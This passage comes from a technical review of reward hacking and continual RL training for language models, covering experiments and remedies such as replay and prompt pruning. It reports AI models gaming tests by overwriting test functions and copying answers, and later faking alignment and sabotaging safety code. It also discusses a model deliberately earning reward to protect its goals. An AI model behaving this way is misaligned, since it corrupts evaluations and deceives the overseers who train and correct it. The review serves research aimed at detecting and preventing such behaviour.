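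This pattern is common enough that Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use it to illustrate reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. The true reward rises at first and then collapses, while the proxy, the reward used in training, keeps climbing. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. They prove that if every stochastic policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Adjusting the weights of Verma's five parts therefore couldn't have ruled out hacking.

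Verma changed the formula instead, to

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × B,

where B is the bonus minus the penalties and σ is the logistic function. The factor in front of B is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that this stopped the hacking.

The formula has its own weakness, because it also cancels the penalties when the answer is wrong. An agent that searches a dozen times and then answers wrongly receives no penalty for the searches. If the penalties exceeded the bonus by more than about 1.37, a perfect answer would score below a wrong one. Small penalty weights prevent this.

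### Coding problems with a known loophole

Coding tasks allow a cleaner measurement, because researchers can run every solution against tests that the model can't change. For *Steering RL Training*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They mentioned in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, and the model could write its own version of that function. Before training, it used this to cheat, or tried to, in only 0.09% of attempts. In every training run, hacks outnumbered correct solutions within about 80 to 100 steps.

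After 200 steps, 79% of the model's answers passed only the tests it had written itself. Another 14% were correct but still replaced the test function. In some runs, these correct answers became rarer late in training.

Hacks earned as much reward as correct answers, so the reward did not push the model to keep writing correct answers instead of hacking. If training rollouts had the same mix, about 31% of groups of 16 would have contained no failures and so provided no training signal. In the other groups, hacks would have made up about 85% of the rewarded attempts and received about that share of the reinforcement.

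Khalifa and colleagues tracked the true reward throughout training on their arithmetic puzzle, where a model could either solve the puzzle or edit files to evade it. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack, while the others got better at the puzzle. The researchers then trained models to imitate 15,599 solutions by a stronger model, about 1.2% of which were hacks. After this step, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate from almost zero to 96.3%, measured when it always chose its most likely token, so it can have solved the puzzle in at most 3.7% of its attempts.

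When the researchers removed the hacks from the imitation data and repeated the reinforcement learning, the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. This is strong evidence that the shortcut displaced the intended behavior, because the starting model and the reinforcement learning were the same. Some models had stopped improving at the puzzle before they switched to hacking, while others gave up correct solutions they were already producing.

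Khalifa and colleagues also tried giving a detected hack a reduced reward of 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, compared with 1 for an honest solution and 0 for a failure. SafeMaze used the same kind of reward scheme, but here hacking fell below 20% and the model kept getting better at the puzzle. The results probably differ because of where training started. The SafeMaze policy could easily reach the safe square, while this model rarely hacked and had just learned from thousands of mostly honest solutions. Stopping the hacks isn't enough by itself, since a strict instruction not to touch the tests also suppressed them, but the true reward fell to zero.

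The training recipe affects how soon hacking takes over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs on LeetCode problems with either of two loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the rollouts were hacks. Sampling more rollouts per problem reduces the share of uninformative groups, but it could also make the onset earlier, because a larger group is more likely to include a rare hack. At the starting hack rate of 0.09% in the Qwen3-4B experiment, a group of 16 rollouts has a 1.4% chance of including a hack, and a group of 64 has a 5.6% chance.

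Hacking also began earlier when easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this happened because the hard problems left for later yielded few correct solutions to compete with the hacks. They used a few small runs to build a simulator, then used it to choose better problem orders. These orders delayed the start of hacking by an average of 96.6%. They reported the rate of honest correct solutions only up to the point when hacking began, so their comparison doesn't show what happened to coding skill afterward.

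Models don't always come to rely on reward hacks. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, they learned hacks very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. But hacking also occurs outside small experiments. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a large coding model, describes agents that passed tests by finding a published fix instead of working out the repair. An agent that searched for such shortcuts found many that the developers hadn't noticed during training.

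### Unused skill and lost skill

These results support the claim that agents stop acquiring the intended skill once a shortcut earns the reward, provided the reward doesn't favor honest work. They are weaker evidence that agents lose skill they already had. A model that rewrites the tests every time may still be able to solve the problem, and the SafeMaze and arithmetic puzzle experiments recorded the policies' behavior while the shortcut was available.

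Retraining a model after closing the loophole could help distinguish the two explanations. If the model has only stopped using the skill, its performance without the loophole should recover after little training. If it has lost the skill, it should need about as much training as it took to learn it the first time, or more if the network has also lost plasticity. None of these experiments made that full comparison.

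Saturation should do no further damage under GRPO, because a group leaves the policy unchanged when every rollout in it hacks successfully. Any loss of skill should happen while hacks are still replacing honest solutions, or result from training on other problems. The search agent lost accuracy before its reward had saturated.

Penalizing hacks can prevent the damage. In *Steering RL Training*, researchers penalized every hack during training, then tested the model on problems without the loophole. Hacking stayed near 0%, and the model solved more problems than one trained without any loophole, though the researchers couldn't explain why. The result depended on a perfect detector. Penalties from less accurate detectors reduced coding performance.

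### From hacked tests to other misconduct

Hacking learned on one task can appear on another. After training models on the arithmetic puzzle, Khalifa and colleagues gave them HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. A language model judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests had done so by cheating. The cheating rate rose from 3% before the puzzle training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

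The models had learned to edit the puzzle's files, but on HumanEval they copied the visible answers into their code, so the behavior that carried over was broader than one trick. The exact cheating rates are harder to interpret because they exclude solutions that failed the visible tests. If a model wrote fewer working solutions after training, its cheating rate would rise even if it cheated no more often.

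*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, found that reward hacking affected behavior in unrelated settings. According to Khalifa and colleagues' summary, Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks later pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. These changes in behavior don't show whether the models could still write correct code.

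Whether misconduct spreads seems to depend on how the training presents the hack. According to *Steering RL Training*, Anthropic prevented the spread in a large model with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts describe exploiting the loophole as acceptable. The hack still earns reward, so the reward alone apparently doesn't determine which tendencies a model learns from hacking.

### Does full reward leave motives uncorrected?

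A model that always earns full reward gives training no failures to correct. The two-action gradient also describes a model that can act from either of two motives. If the first has probability *p* and the two succeed at rates *s*₁ and *s*₂, the log of their odds changes at the rate

2*p*(1 − *p*)(*s*₁ − *s*₂).

If both motives always lead to full reward, the rate is zero for any *p*. Harmful and good motives that produce rewarded behavior then both survive. This result follows from the update rule for a very simple policy. None of the experiments here measured a model's motives before and after saturation.

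*Steering RL Training* provides the closest experimental evidence. In one set of runs, researchers removed every true hack from the update but kept correct solutions that also replaced the test function. Those solutions earned full reward, and the model replaced the function more often. True hacks then rose slowly to 0.9%, even though the model had never received reward for one. As the argument implies, training failed to correct a tendency that didn't lower the score.

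Full reward may leave a model's motives uncorrected, but those aren't necessarily the motives it had at the start. In Anthropic's study, the models behaved differently in unrelated settings after they learned to hack, and learning the hack required updates from unequal rewards. A model whose reward has saturated could therefore keep motives it picked up during training before that point.

A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a blog post about how training might select for particular kinds of reasoning, suggests that a model might deliberately earn high reward to protect its goals if it understands how training would change it. This argument is theoretical, and it assumes that the model already has goals to protect and reasons about its training.

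### Does a shortcut turn an agent into a reward seeker?

A policy can take actions that earn reward without representing reward. *Physics of RL* reserves the term "reward-seeker" for a model that, across many environments, habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts accordingly. Such a model may want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent control its own reward signal by choosing what it observes. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, says they showed that reinforcement-learning agents will choose to use it. LessWrong's entry on the *delusion box* explains that such an agent's utility depends only on its inputs, so it would replace them with whatever inputs indicate maximum reward, regardless of the effect on the world.

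The agent in this argument already chooses its actions by the reward it expects to observe. A network trained with policy gradients needn't choose that way, even though both are called reinforcement learners. The argument shows how a reward seeker would behave if it had the box, but not whether training produces a reward seeker.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model in which each attempt either involves reasoning about reward or relies on a task-specific skill. Both approaches improve with practice and can eventually earn full reward. Reasoning about reward can win in a single environment if it is more successful at the start or improves fast enough to overtake the task-specific skill.

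The formula for two motives suggests that easy reward could prevent reward-seeking from taking over. If 1% of attempts start out as reward-seeking and only those succeed, their share takes 54 time units to reach 50%, as in the reward swap. If their success rate is only 0.2 higher than that of other attempts, this takes about 270 time units, and halfway through that time their share is still only about 2%. If the task-specific skill earns full reward by then, the advantage disappears and the share stops growing. This calculation assumes a fixed advantage until that point, whereas in the post the advantage changes with practice.

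Diverse training could have the opposite effect. If reasoning about reward carries over from one environment to another, each new environment reinforces it further. In the post's simulations, enough diversity made reward-seeking dominant even when it started out very rare. This result depends on assuming that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as task-specific skills. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing them in language models. One commenter objects that the model should include how hard a skill is to learn, since reward-seeking that only builds on a task-specific skill might not be worth learning.

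The experiments with shortcuts don't settle whether models seek reward. Khalifa and colleagues interpret the switch from editing files to copying test answers as a general disposition to exploit flawed rewards. A reward seeker would make the same switch, but so would a model that had learned to take the easiest route to passing visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues also point out that reward hacking requires only a loophole, not a hidden agenda.

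Çağatan and Zhao's gridworlds include a puzzle much like the delusion box. In Tomato Watering, the agent can water plants or alter its own observations so that every plant looks watered. GPT-5-mini, which had no training on the puzzle, earned 13.3 in observed reward and 3.4 in hidden reward, which suggests it sometimes altered its observations. But the estimated maximum observed reward was about 55, and an agent that understood the reward and tried only to maximize it would have come much closer to that, though GPT-5-mini's prompt didn't include what earned reward.

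## Trials of designs for continual training

Anyone who keeps training a model has to decide what to do with the tasks it has already solved, even if it solved them without exploiting the reward. Leaving them in the pool uses rollouts on groups whose advantages are all zero. If half the groups in a batch are like this, averaging over the batch halves the update, and fewer groups remain to average out the noise. Removing the solved tasks saves those rollouts, but updates on the remaining tasks still change parameters that the solved ones depend on, so the model can lose a skill without any drop in reward.

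### A pool of 1,000 tasks

Suppose a model solves 600 of the 1,000 prompts in a pool 99% of the time, 300 half the time and 100 only 1% of the time. A group of *n* rollouts is informative unless all of them succeed or all of them fail, so for a prompt with success rate *p* the chance of an informative group is

1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With eight rollouts, the chance that a group is informative is 99.2% at a success rate of 0.5, but only 7.7% at 0.99 or 0.01. The three kinds of prompt then give about 46, 298 and 8 informative groups, or 352 in all. With 32 rollouts, they give about 165, 300 and 28, or 493 in all.

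| Design | Rollouts | Informative groups | Informative groups per 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 rollouts per prompt | 8,000 | 352 | 44 |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 32,000 | 493 | 15 |
| Drop the 600 easiest prompts, 8 rollouts each | 3,200 | 305 | 95 |
| Replace those 600 with tasks solved half the time, 8 rollouts each | 8,000 | 901 | 113 |

Using larger groups requires 24,000 more rollouts and adds 141 informative groups. Replacing the easiest prompts adds 549 informative groups with no extra sampling, if the trainer can find 600 suitable tasks. Replacement adds more informative groups than larger groups do as long as the model solves each new task between about 5% and 95% of the time.

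Larger groups catch more of the rare successes on the 100 hardest prompts, where replacement doesn't help. A trainer could get that benefit with less compute by giving 32 rollouts to those prompts alone, which would take 2,400 extra rollouts and add about 20 informative groups. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) proposes giving more rollouts to harder prompts.

The number of informative groups is only a rough guide to learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) varied the group size from 8 to 32 with the total rollouts per batch fixed. The learning curves barely changed, although in the example pool 8,000 rollouts would yield 352 informative groups at size 8 and 123 at size 32. A likely reason is that a larger group gives a steadier estimate of the same gradient. Without division by the group's standard deviation, a prompt's average update is proportional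 to *p*(1 − *p*)(*n* − 1)/*n*, so going from 8 to 32 rollouts raises it by only 11%.

### Forgetting solved problems

The effective training data can change even when the pool of prompts stays the same. At first, 85% of the informative groups in the example come from the 300 half-solved prompts. Suppose training raises the success rate to 99% on those prompts and to 50% on the 100 hardest. The 100 hardest then supply 59% of the informative groups and the 300 supply only 14%, although the trainer still samples every prompt equally often.

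In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied whether such shifts make a model lose abilities. For each problem, they compared the model's current success rate with its best rate so far. The average shortfall is the unrecovered loss, and the average rise from the starting rate to the best rate is the attained gain. Net improvement equals the gain minus the loss, so accuracy can rise even when the model forgets a lot.

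To isolate the effect of order, they ran GRPO and saved every rollout with a positive advantage. They then trained two copies of the starting model to imitate these rollouts, one in the order GRPO had produced them and the other in random order. Each copy saw every rollout once. The table shows the results for Llama3.2-3B-Instruct on programming problems.

| Order of solutions | Attained gain (points) | Unrecovered loss (points) | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
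|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.8 | 12.4 | 53.2% | 71.2% |
| Random | 37.5 | 4.3 | 57.0% | 77.6% |

The copy trained in the original order reached higher peaks on individual problems but kept less of what it had gained. The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and task, a lower pass@64 in five, and a lower pass@1 in four.

Uninformative groups explain at most part of this. Rollouts from fully solved groups have zero advantage, so the saved data left them out. When Shen and colleagues put them back, the Llama model's unrecovered loss hardly changed, at 12.5 points in the original order and 4.1 in random order. The policy also settles on particular ways of answering during training, so a copy that sees the latest and narrowest solutions last may become narrow too. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of changes in which prompts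 provide a training signal.

Forgetting also occurred during ordinary GRPO. Qwen3-8B's unrecovered loss reached 17.5 points on math test problems, but estimated losses on the programming problems used for training stayed small.

### Replaying solutions and revisiting prompts

Shen and colleagues' remedy stores correct solutions as training produces them. Each GRPO update includes a small imitation term that raises the probability of some of these solutions. The method is more likely to replay problems with a low recent success rate, and after replaying a problem, it temporarily lowers the chance of choosing that problem again.

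| Model and task | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, with replay | Pass@64, before training | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, math | 34.4% | 41.3% | 77.3% | 68.8% | 75.5% |
| Llama3.2-3B, programming | 60.5% | 59.6% | 80.8% | 69.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, letter arithmetic | 31.8% | 58.6% | 22.4% | 31.8% | 59.4% |

Replay raised pass@64 in all eight combinations tested and reduced unrecovered loss in seven. But in all six math and programming combinations, attained gain was lower with replay, and pass@64 still ended slightly below the untrained model's.

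In the letter-arithmetic puzzles, each letter stands for a digit. Under plain GRPO, reward stopped rising far below its maximum. Pass@1 and pass@64 were both 31.8%, so the model solved about a third of the test puzzles essentially every time and never solved the others in 64 attempts. The share of training prompts with nonzero advantages fell to zero, and learning stopped. Learning could continue with replay because imitating a stored solution raises its probability even if the policy no longer samples it.

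Shen and colleagues also tried a baseline that averaged the last 64 or 128 rewards for each prompt, so that a group of responses with identical rewards could still have nonzero advantages. On programming problems, this improved pass@1 over plain GRPO but preserved less coverage than replay did. On math, a KL penalty reduced the gains and still allowed more forgetting than replay did, since it protects only what the starting model could do.

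In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the model retry prompts it has already solved instead of replaying stored solutions. Their method, ReMind, adds a quarter of the prompts the model newly solves to a queue. Every fifth step, up to a tenth of the batch comes from this queue, so retried prompts make up about 2% of all training prompts. If any new attempt at a prompt fails, the prompt goes back into the queue. If all attempts succeed, it leaves the queue.

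Of 1,275 such reviews, 269 (21%) contained both successes and failures. This figure alone doesn't prove forgetting, because a prompt with a steady 97% success rate would produce at least one failure in 22% of groups of eight. A comparison with plain GRPO is more informative. Of the prompts that had passed review by step 200, the model trained with ReMind later failed at least one of 16 attempts on 11.5%, compared with 15.3% for the model trained with GRPO. This comparison still favors ReMind somewhat, because its own model had solved these prompts.

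Qin and colleagues also tested when to review solved prompts. Starting from the same checkpoint, they reviewed them either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further behind the model's performance on the delayed prompts was when their review began.

On eight tests with images and text, ReMind raised GRPO's average score from 60.3 to 64.1. Three repeat runs of ReMind gave nearly the same average, but Qin and colleagues didn't repeat the GRPO run. Using 10% of prompts for review instead of 2% lowered the score to 62.8, perhaps because it displaced new problems. Reviewing random prompts that the model had seen before, solved or not, gave 62.9. About 70% of the gain therefore came from repeating old prompts, and the rest from choosing those on which the model had slipped.

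Other methods use stored rollouts to create reward differences. *R3* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds old failures to groups where every attempt succeeds and old successes to groups where every attempt fails. For a solved prompt, the old failures may be mistakes that the model no longer makes. Discouraging such unlikely answers usually lowers entropy, so the method restores a gradient but risks narrowing the policy. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) adds a past success only when every new attempt fails. It samples in stages and stops after the first success, which saves rollouts on easy prompts but doesn't create a learning signal from them.

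### Filtering and resampling

The simplest filter leaves uninformative groups out of the batch average. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, replaces them through dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full of groups that each contain both successes and failures. When the developers added this step to a recipe with four other changes, Qwen2.5-32B's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 42 to 50. The size of the gain may depend on those other changes.

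The extra sampling can take a lot of compute. In the example pool, filling a batch with 1,000 informative groups would require sampling about 2,840. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating 3 to 9 times as many samples per batch. *DAPO* argues that training needn't take much longer, because the few longest answers usually determine how long generation takes. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that comparing methods by number of updates doesn't count the extra sampling.

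A trainer could instead keep sampling the same prompt until it produces both a success and a failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* shows that this takes

1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1

rollouts on average. That is 3 rollouts at a success rate of 0.5 and 100 at 0.99 or 0.01. Doing this for the whole example pool would take about 71,000 rollouts, nearly all of them on the 700 prompts at the two extremes. The paper recommends choosing such prompts less often.

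Resampling doesn't always help. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, and after that the run with dynamic sampling did worse than the run without it. The paper suggests that the filter can remove a prompt's correct answers and leave only bad ones to compare. That explanation doesn't match DAPO's filter, which removes a prompt's whole group of answers.

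*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) objects that on hard prompts, dynamic sampling amplifies the penalty for wrong answers more than the reward for right ones. With groups of eight and a 1% success rate, the average penalty per wrong answer grows about fifteenfold, because filtering removes every wrong answer that has zero advantage. But filtering doesn't change the advantages in the remaining groups, which still add up to zero within each group. It changes how much each prompt contributes to the batch, not the balance between reward and penalty within a group.

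### Pruning and favoring uncertain tasks

Khatri and colleagues permanently removed prompts once the model had solved them at least 90% of the time. They fitted a curve to each run's success rate on held-out problems to estimate the ceiling it would approach with more compute. Removing these prompts raised the ceiling for a model with 8 billion parameters, as did leaving uninformative groups out of the average. They then combined these steps with several others and tested removing each step in turn. Most of the resulting runs reached similar ceilings.

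Khatri and colleagues prune prompts that have become easy because such prompts usually stay easy. Qin and colleagues' reviews are more consistent with this than they appear, since 79% of the solved prompts passed again and one failure in eight doesn't make a prompt hard. Liu, Qian and colleagues saw similar persistence in their tool-calling experiments. It is still unclear how much the exceptions matter. Khatri and colleagues measured average success, which can rise even if the model loses problems that it solved only occasionally. A 90% threshold also removes prompts that still carry some signal, because a prompt solved exactly 90% of the time produces both successes and failures in about 81% of groups of 16 attempts.

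A gentler approach keeps every prompt but samples those with the most variable rewards more often. With pass-or-fail rewards, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, so it is highest when *p* is 0.5. In the example pool, sampling prompts in proportion to their variance would give 92% of the draws to the 300 half-solved prompts, and about 91% of groups would be informative. But the model would practice each of those prompts about three times as often as under equal sampling, so it would master them sooner and the trainer would need new ones.

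In Qin and colleagues' comparison, a variance-based curriculum called VCRL averaged 63.4 on eight tests, compared with 60.3 for GRPO and 61.0 for DAPO. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that choosing prompts well can matter more than discarding uninformative groups after sampling them.

### Easy tasks as a route to hard ones

Removing easy tasks can also remove the practice a model needs for harder ones. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and asked for the path from the center to a given endpoint. When the graph had ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never succeeded, so every reward was zero. Plain reinforcement learning failed, as did a method that rewards intermediate steps, one that assigns credit more precisely, and one that encourages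 at least one success among several attempts.

Adding an equal number of smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes, solved the problem without changing the algorithm. The model learned the smaller graphs first and then the large ones. A model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65% of the large ones, so most of the necessary skill carried over.

Even easier graphs didn't help on their own. When the added graphs had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. When they had five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. In both cases, reward leveled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. Mixing all the sizes raised reward to 1.

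Easy reward can therefore help or hinder learning, depending on what the model has to learn to earn it. The useful graphs required a systematic search, and the method still worked on larger graphs. The result comes from one kind of puzzle and one small model. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) first reported it in a September post. They also reported that imitating a stronger model's solutions helped.

Models can also write new tasks when the existing ones run out. Prakash and Buvanesh cite *Self-Questioning Language Models*, in which a model generates its own subtasks and ways of checking them. This could provide an endless supply of tasks at a suitable difficulty, but a checker written by the same model may share its mistakes, as can happen when a model is trained on self-agreement.

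*Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025) used outside models to write and check questions for training a smaller search agent. Two models with web access wrote the questions, and a question stayed in the set only if both found the same answer and a third model without web access failed. This produced about 5,000 questions. The filter checks that a question needs a search, but it doesn't match the difficulty to the agent's current skill.

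### Do hard tasks encourage hacking?

Critics of current training say developers rely too heavily on tasks at the limit of a model's ability, which it might solve once in 64 attempts. They argue that the pressure of such tasks trains a model to pursue only its score, and so to cheat. They propose less reinforcement learning and easier tasks, such as ones the model solves once in four attempts.

Easier tasks would improve the immediate signal. With groups of eight, a task solved once in 64 attempts gives an informative group 12% of the time, compared with 90% for a task solved once in four. But the model may then never learn skills that only the harder tasks require.

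Under the formula for two competing motives, hacking grows relative to honest work at a rate proportional to the difference between their success rates. For a hack that always works, that difference is 0.98 if honest attempts succeed once in 64 tries and 0.75 if they succeed once in four. Switching to the easier tasks would therefore slow the spread of hacking by only about a quarter. To slow it tenfold, honest attempts would have to succeed about 90% of the time. If a checker rejects the hack, honest work grows relative to hacking instead, at any difficulty where honest attempts sometimes succeed.

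The experiments give the objection partial support. SafeMaze showed that a weak skill makes an easy alternative more attractive. The early hacking in Deng and colleagues' easy-first runs may also be evidence that hard tasks are a risk, if the later, harder problems caused it. But the hacking also shows that starting with easy problems doesn't protect a model.

However, difficulty isn't enough to cause hacking, since accurate penalties prevented it on the same programming problems in *Steering RL Training*. A direct test of the objection would vary task difficulty while keeping the loophole and the amount of training the same, and none of these experiments did that.

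### Designs tested together

Most trials add one method to GRPO, but a continual system would need several at once. The table lists combinations that researchers have tested.

| Combination | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO and review of solved prompts | Qin and colleagues | Review raised the average score from 61.0 to 64.5 |
| Variance-based curriculum and review | Qin and colleagues | Review raised the average score from 63.4 to 65.0 |
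| Pruning and leaving out uninformative groups, within a larger recipe | Khatri and colleagues | Learning stayed predictable up to 100,000 GPU-hours |
| Pruning, larger advantages and reuse of past successes | Singh and colleagues | Entropy and gradients stayed higher than with GRPO |

Review added 3.8 points to plain GRPO but only 1.5 to the variance-based curriculum, so the benefits of review and the curriculum seem to overlap partly. Singh and colleagues' design produces higher gradients partly because it multiplies the advantages by the ratio of total groups to informative groups.

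*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) combined filtering out uninformative groups with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. On hard problems, training was unstable and entropy exploded, even when the filter also applied to the penalty and the bonus. Training was most stable without the penalty and the bonus, so the researchers kept them only for easy problems.

These trials measured scores, and some also tracked entropy or forgetting. None used both task selection and replay while also checking for reward hacking and testing whether the network could still learn an unrelated task. The methods for restoring plasticity come mostly from separate experiments on much smaller networks.

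### The order of checks

A trainer should first check whether the model's success is genuine, because the other remedies can make a hidden shortcut worse. Replay would reinforce stored hacks, and pruning would remove the tasks on which the model cheats, along with the chance to correct the cheating. The trainer should run the stricter checker and the fresh problems before marking a prompt as solved.

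A trainer can check for a learning signal by tracking the shares of all-correct and all-wrong groups, which show whether the pool needs harder or easier tasks. When harder tasks replace solved ones, a small share of rollouts should still go to the old ones. The trainer should estimate success rates from several past groups rather than one.

To check whether coverage is intact, a trainer can track unrecovered loss on a fixed set of problems, with many attempts at each. The best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high, so Shen and colleagues reduced this bias by using half of the attempts to choose the best checkpoint and the other half to score it. Where a task has many good answers, the trainer should also count distinct correct solutions. If coverage is falling, replay is the remedy with the most direct evidence.

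**Can the network still learn a new task?** This check takes the most compute, and the trainer runs it on a copy to avoid disturbing the main model. The copy and an earlier checkpoint each start with a fresh optimizer and train on the same worked solutions to an unfamiliar task. If the copy learns more slowly than the checkpoint, new tasks and replay won't be enough, and the network itself needs repair.
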